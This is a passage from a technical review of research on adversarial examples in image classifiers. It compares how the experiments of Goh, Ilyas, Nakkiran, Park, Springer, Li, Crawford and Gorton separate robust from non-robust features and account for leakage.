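Goh ends by saying that finding a succinct definition that separates the two cases is an open problem, and Engstrom and colleagues agree that it is important. The suppressor example suggests that this is hard because a definition must account for what the fragile part of a feature adds to the robust features, not just whether that part predicts the label by itself. This requires some way of dividing a feature into parts.

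One approach is to fix the parts in advance. *A High Dimensional Statistical Model for Adversarial Training* (2024) measures usefulness and robustness separately for each block of features in a linear model. If x1 and x2 belong to different blocks, the contaminated feature is not a problem, but someone has to choose the blocks.

Tsilivis and Kempe (2022), in *What Can the Neural Tangent Kernel Tell Us About Adversarial Robustness?*, used features determined by the network's architecture and training data. The neural tangent kernel describes how a very wide network learns, and its eigenvectors split the network's prediction into a sum of separate features. Among the first 100 features for cars and planes in CIFAR-10, they found many that were useful but not robust, whereas Goh had found no such singular vectors for trucks and frogs. They measured usefulness on held-out images, so chance correlations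 in the training data can't explain the result. They say Goh's linear models are the only earlier work they know of that explicitly demonstrates such features.

Their definition still doesn't distinguish between the two constructions. It replaces correlation with accuracy. In the example above, 0.01·x1 + x2 classifies about 68% of inputs correctly, and almost none under attack. A kernel feature could be such a mixture.

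*Feature Purification* (Allen-Zhu and Li, 2020) shows that something similar to contamination happens inside a network. It proves that, in certain two-layer networks, ordinary training gives each neuron a large robust component and a small fragile one, called the dense mixture. Adversarial training mostly removes the mixture and keeps the rest. However, the mixture builds up because it correlates with the labels on average, so it isn't useless in the way x2 is, and real features may well fall between Goh's two examples.

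Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) redefine usefulness in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, requiring a feature to work under several training methods, including some that learn from images without labels. They score a feature by its worst result across these methods, relative to training on the original images. On CIFAR-10, robust features scored 0.79 and non-robust ones 0.31. This shows that non-robust features are less versatile, but a feature that suits only one training method can fail the test and still be useful for that method.

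The closest attempt so far classifies individual adversarial examples instead of features. Crawford and colleagues train four more networks that differ from the attacked one only in their random starting weights, and measure how much a perturbation changes their average output. If the output changes about as much as it differs between ordinary images of the two classes, they conclude that the attack used predictive features of the data. If the output barely changes, they call the example an adversarial bug.

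This would identify contamination as a bug if each network had learned a different useless direction. But networks trained on the same images may learn the same one, as they would in Ranade and Sahai's model, where the useless part comes from the training examples. The attack would then fool all of them without using any real information about the classes. Training the comparison networks on different images would help separate these cases.

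None of these proposals has become standard. *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images* (2026) still calls a feature non-robust if a small perturbation makes it correlate with a different class, and Goh's contaminated feature meets that description.

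## Other experiments that separate robust from non-robust signals

Goh looked for leakage using ten features he fixed in advance. Other researchers instead changed the perturbations or the test labels and observed what a new network learned.

### Datasets built with a robust network

The 25.2% and 5.8% accuracies mentioned above come from versions of D_rand and D_det that Ilyas and colleagues built by attacking a robust classifier. For D_det, they also scored each new classifier twice on the ordinary CIFAR-10 test images, once with the true labels and once with every label shifted to the next class, so that "deer" counts as the right answer for a cat.

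| Network attacked to build D_det | Accuracy on true labels | Accuracy on shifted labels |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Standard | 43.7% | 16.2% |
| Robust | 5.8% | 65.5% |

Both rows use the same photographs and labelling rule, and differ only in the perturbations. The 43.7% must therefore come from something PGD adds when attacking a standard network. Small perturbations rarely change a robust network's prediction, so attacking one adds little that predicts the new class. The new classifier then learns to call cats "deer", as a person would from the same pictures.

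The 65.5% figure also shows that the robust features in D_det are easy to learn. They were just as available in the standard version, but the classifier used them much less. Engstrom and colleagues cite this comparison in their reply to Goh.

The 25.2% for D_rand may be close to Goh's figure only by coincidence. An attack on a robust network has to change robust features directly, so it probably leaks more of them than the attack that produced the original D_rand.

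Ilyas and colleagues also tested their classifiers on CIFAR-10.1, a new test set that other researchers had collected to check whether years of reuse had inflated scores on the original test set. The D_det classifier scored 44% and the D_rand classifier 55%. They also trained five different architectures on a D_det made with a ResNet-50, and the architectures that learned most from it were also the ones that the ResNet-50's adversarial examples fooled most often. A network with a different architecture can't copy the ResNet-50's weights, so the perturbations must carry information that other networks can use.

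### Perturbations that do not transfer

To make perturbations without the blue tint of his dog-and-plane example, Nakkiran trained ten extra ResNet-18 networks from different random starting weights. Each step of his version of PGD lowers both the attacked network's loss for the new class and the ten other networks' average loss for the original class. The resulting image fools the attacked network, while the others still classify it as a dog.

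He then built D_det with ordinary and modified attacks, under both L2 and L∞ limits. The L∞ limit capped the change to any single pixel value at 8/255. "Transfer" below is how often an attack makes a newly trained network predict the intended class.

| Attack | Transfer | Accuracy on true labels | Accuracy on shifted labels |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| L2, ordinary | 82.5% | 33.2% | 27.3% |
| L2, modified | 1.7% | 2.8% | 70.8% |
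| L∞, ordinary | 52.1% | 23.7% | 40.4% |
| L∞, modified | 0.8% | 2.5% | 75.9% |

The modified attacks succeed against their target network more than 98% of the time, but a new network trained on the resulting examples learns nothing about the true classes. Nakkiran concludes that some adversarial examples are "just bugs" of one network, although ordinary PGD finds useful features.

Engstrom and colleagues accept this, since their thesis needs only some adversarial examples to come from useful features. They also take the result as evidence that perturbations transfer when they contain features that generalise. The perturbations in Nakkiran's dataset barely transfer, and models learn almost nothing from it, which places it on the same trend line as their five architectures.

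However, transfer doesn't distinguish leakage from non-robust features. A blue tint would influence other networks too, and Nakkiran's method suppresses anything the ten extra networks respond to, robust or not. When Crawford and colleagues applied the method to D_rand with four extra networks, accuracy fell from 62.0% to 11.3%, close to chance, so any accuracy that came from leakage was lost too.

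The L∞ results also complicate the MIT group's argument that a D_det classifier would mostly predict the shifted labels if PGD had leaked only a weak signal. Under Nakkiran's ordinary L∞ attack, the classifier predicts the shifted label 40.4% of the time and the true label 23.7% of the time, so training on D_det does not always produce a preference for non-robust features. Still, 23.7% is far above the roughly 7% expected from a classifier that has learned only the shifted labels.

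Nakkiran's L2 limit of 2.5 is five times the limit in the original experiment and ten times the radius at which Goh certified his features. An attack of that size could reverse some features that Goh would count as robust, so the 33.2% is weaker evidence about non-robust features than the original 43.7%.

Nakkiran also built a problem that, he argues, has no non-robust features under any reasonable definition. The images are all black or all white with a little pixel noise, and 10% of the labels are wrong. A simple linear rule withstands changes of up to 0.9 per pixel. When a ResNet-18 is trained on 10,000 of these images until it fits 99.9% of them, including those with wrong labels, a change of 0.01 makes it fail on almost every test image. Stopping training after one pass through the data gives a robust classifier.

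He calls the definition in Ilyas and colleagues' paper vacuous, because for every robust feature there is a non-robust one that takes the same values on all real data. Goh's contaminated feature is an example if the useless direction has no variance. Adding that direction then leaves the feature's values on real images unchanged, but lets an attacker change the feature by perturbing an image along that direction.

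### Random and shifted labels in a linear model

A short calculation accounts for the direction of most of these results. Take two classes and two uncorrelated features, a robust one with usefulness r and a non-robust one with usefulness n. The attack moves them towards the new label by s_r and s_n. A simple learner gives each feature a weight equal to its correlation with the training label:

- With random labels, the weights are s_r and s_n.
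- With swapped labels, the weights are s_r − r and s_n − n, because each feature starts out pointing to the old class.

The correlation of the learner's output with the true label on ordinary images, up to a scale factor, is then

r·s_r + n·s_n for random labels, and

r·(s_r − r) + n·(s_n − n) for swapped labels.

The leakage term, r·s_r, appears with both random and swapped labels. It adds to the score when labels are random, but when they are swapped it only offsets part of the penalty r². It can't offset all of it because a feature is robust only if the attack moves it by less than r. A positive score with swapped labels must therefore come from the non-robust feature.

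With r = 0.6 and n = 0.5, and invented values for the shifts:

| Attack | s_r | s_n | Random labels | Swapped labels |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| On a standard network | 0.1 | 2 | 1.06 | 0.45 |
| On a robust network | 0.2 | 0 | 0.12 | −0.49 |
| Modified not to transfer | 0 | 0 | 0 | −0.61 |

The signs match the experiments. Attacks on a standard network gave above-chance accuracy with both random and shifted labels, while attacks on a robust network did so only with random labels. Crawford and colleagues' non-transferable attacks gave 11.3% accuracy with random labels and 7.8% with shifted labels.

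The sizes mean little. The model also can't reproduce Nakkiran's ordinary L∞ result, where accuracy is above chance on both the true and the shifted labels. A deep network with ten classes can rely on robust features for some images and non-robust features for others.

### One perturbation for many images

Park and colleagues returned to leakage because they were studying universal perturbations, which carry a much weaker signal. A universal perturbation is a single pattern that pushes many different images towards the same class. They built a version of D_rand with these patterns, using a ten-class subset of ImageNet and an L2 limit of 6. A new network trained on it reached 23.2% accuracy on ordinary test images, compared with 74.5% for ordinary perturbations. On CIFAR-10 the figures were 23.3% and 64.3%. Accuracy was 57.1% when each pattern had to work on only two images and 34.3% when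 it had to work on 16.

Leakage could plausibly explain all of an accuracy as low as 23.2%. Park and colleagues tested this with L∞ perturbations, for which the random-label accuracy was 26.5%. When they shifted the labels as in D_det, the new network still scored up to 19.1% on true labels. That figure is probably a little high, because it is the best of several training settings, chosen by test accuracy. But chance is 10%, and robust features should push the score below that.

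They then adapted Goh's method to deep networks. They froze a network trained on the original images and trained only a linear classifier on its last-layer activations, using the universal-perturbation data with random labels.

| Source of the frozen features | Accuracy on ordinary test images |
| --- | --- |
| Standard network | 36.9% |
| Standard network, different starting weights | 35.0% |
| Standard network, different architecture (VGG16) | 26.4% |
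| Robust network | 22.3% |

The 22.3% comes from following Goh's suggestion to replace his linear features with nonlinear ones from a robust network. It isn't the bound he wanted for D_rand, because the experiment used universal perturbations and images from outside CIFAR-10. No one in this line of work has reported the same measurement for the ordinary perturbations behind the 63.3%.

The features are also less certain to be robust than Goh's. Their source network withstands the attack on 59.2% of test images, but that is weak evidence that any particular activation is robust. Goh could calculate the worst case for each of his features exactly.

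Park and colleagues infer from the gap between 22.3% with frozen robust features and 26.5% from scratch that leakage can't explain the whole signal. The gap is weak evidence, because a network trained from scratch could find robust features that the frozen ones miss. The frozen features were also learned from correctly labelled images, which is probably why standard features reach 36.9%, well above 26.5%. The shifted-label test is more convincing because it doesn't depend on assumptions about which robust features a network can find.

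They also tested whether amplifying a universal perturbation would reveal faint robust features. If it contained any, multiplying it by a large enough factor should eventually change a robust network's prediction. Scaling up a "bird" pattern fooled standard networks increasingly often but did not affect the robust network at any scale they tried.

### Entangled features

Magnified universal perturbations often contain recognisable fragments, such as a bird's head, even though robust networks ignore the perturbations. A fragile signal can therefore still be related to something a person would recognise. Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon (2021) propose in *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* that many non-robust features respond to small parts of larger patterns, such as a cat's whiskers, rather than to unrelated quirks of the dataset.

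To test this, Springer and colleagues trained classifiers on their own versions of D_rand and D_det, and scored them on images meant to contain only robust features. They made these images with the activation-matching method that Ilyas and colleagues used for their "non-robust dataset", but with a robust network. Each image kept the label of the picture whose activations it was made to match. If non-robust features were unrelated to robust ones, a classifier that had learned only non-robust features should do no better than chance on these images.

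The D_rand classifier scored about 21.4% to 23.3% on CIFAR-10, depending on the robustness of the network used to make the images. Leakage could explain that, so the D_det classifier served as the control. It scored between 11.1% and 14.3%, where chance is 10%. On a nine-class version of ImageNet, the D_det classifier scored between 21.8% and 24.4%, where chance is 11.1%.

The CIFAR-10 margins are small, although larger than sampling error on 10,000 images. The ImageNet margins look better, but if that test set has as many dogs as Restricted ImageNet, a classifier can beat 11.1% just by answering "dog" often. The evidence suggests that some entanglement exists but doesn't show how much.

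Entanglement would make leakage harder to define. If an attack sharpens a dog's whiskers, the same pixel changes alter a non-robust whisker feature a lot and a robust cat feature a little. Goh's measurement would count the small change as leakage, and Ilyas and colleagues would count the large one as a non-robust feature. D_det still shows which way the robust feature points overall, but it can't split the perturbation into two signals.

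Springer and colleagues also found that slightly robust networks have more in common with other networks than standard ones do. A standard classifier scored 58.3% on images made to match another standard network's activations, and 79.9% when the other network was robust to perturbations of size 1/16. Attacks computed on slightly robust networks also transferred better, especially those aimed at a specific class. A perturbation that transfers well may therefore use more than just the most fragile features.

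### Disputes over the "robust" dataset

Ilyas and colleagues also used the activation-matching method to make a "robust dataset" for training. A model trained on it in the ordinary way reached 85.4% accuracy on unmodified CIFAR-10 images and 48.2% under L2 attacks of size 0.25. A model trained the same way on the original images reached only 4.5% under those attacks. They took this as evidence that removing non-robust features from the data removes much of the vulnerability.

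Li and colleagues dispute both halves of the division. They used the usefulness scores described above to compare four training methods: ordinary supervised learning, contrastive learning (which matches altered copies of the same image), masked image modelling (which fills in hidden patches), and diffusion (which removes noise). Non-robust features did well only in supervised learning. With contrastive learning on CIFAR-10, for example, they reached 0.43 of the accuracy obtained from the original images, while robust features reached 0.79. Adversarial examples made for networks trained by one method rarely fooled networks trained by another. Li and colleagues conclude that non-robust features are shortcuts tied to one training method.

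The low scores may partly reflect how they made the data. Their non-robust example images look like noise, and a network that learns by filling in patches or matching altered copies is trained without the labels that would make faint patterns in that noise useful to learn. The same features might be more useful in ordinary photographs.

Li and colleagues' non-robust dataset resembles D_rand in that the starting image doesn't predict the label, so robust features could leak into it. They don't test for this, but if much had leaked, the other three methods would probably have scored better, since robust features work well with all of them.

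They report that networks trained on the robust dataset by the other methods have almost no robustness, and that even supervised training gives only limited protection against AutoAttack, a collection of strong standard attacks. They question whether anyone can extract truly robust features from real data.

Crawford and colleagues found the same weakness but explain it differently. In their replication, a network trained on the robust dataset kept 42.2% accuracy under L∞ attacks of 3/255 but only 2.0% at 8/255. An adversarially trained network kept 61.6% at 8/255. By their test for adversarial bugs, described earlier, fewer than 10% of the successful attacks at 8/255 were bugs. The rest used features of the data, so the network had learned non-robust features from a dataset meant to exclude them.

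Their explanation is that a dataset doesn't determine which features a network will use. Robust features are partly made up of non-robust ones, and ordinary training can pick out the non-robust parts. This affects some of the experiments above more than others. Goh's ten features are fixed formulas, so their robustness doesn't depend on what any dataset contains. But the 25.2% from attacks on a robust network may include some non-robust signal, and the test images of Springer and colleagues may also contain non-robust features.

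Crawford and colleagues also measured how large an attack must be to reach features of the data. The average L2 size on CIFAR-10 was 0.38 for standard networks and 1.61 for adversarially trained ones. The original experiment's limit of 0.5 lies between the two, which fits the contrast between 43.7% and 5.8% for D_det. Very small attacks exploited bugs more often. At 1/255 per pixel, 64.3% of successful attacks on a standard network barely changed the comparison networks' output, compared with only 0.2% at 8/255.

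Their measure doesn't detect leakage. It would count a blue tint that pushed all four comparison networks towards "plane" as a use of data features, just as it would count a non-robust texture.

### Superposition

Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, attribute the fragility to superposition, a way for networks to store more features than they have units. A layer with 20 units can represent 100 features, if few are active at once, by giving each a direction that overlaps slightly with others. The overlaps usually cause little trouble, but an attacker can slightly activate many overlapping features so that together they look like a strong response from one feature that isn't there.

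Gorton and Lewis trained small models to compress 100 inputs into 20 units and then reconstruct them. They controlled the amount of superposition by varying how often each input was active. Models with more superposition were generally easier to attack, and adversarial training reduced superposition. Gorton and Lewis couldn't control or directly measure superposition in ResNet-18, so they used sparse autoencoders, which try to reconstruct a layer's activity from a small number of active features. The activity of robust networks was easier to reconstruct this way. PGD attacks on the standard network raised the number of active features in the last stage from about 126 to 351.

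This account attributes non-robustness to how the network represents features, whereas Ilyas and colleagues define it by how a feature responds to perturbed inputs. A tail detector might be robust in a network that has a separate direction for each feature and fragile in one where many features have to share directions. The definition Ilyas and colleagues use would count the two detectors as different features, even if both respond to tails in ordinary photographs.

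Gorton and Lewis did not train on D_rand or D_det, so they did not measure leakage. They suggest that training on mislabelled adversarial images works because attacks contain interfering combinations of useful features. But if an attack that makes a network classify a cat as a deer adds traces of features unrelated to deer, a new network should learn nothing about real deer from them, unless its own features overlap in much the same way. To test this, one could compare the overlaps in networks that learn well from D_det with those in networks that learn poorly.
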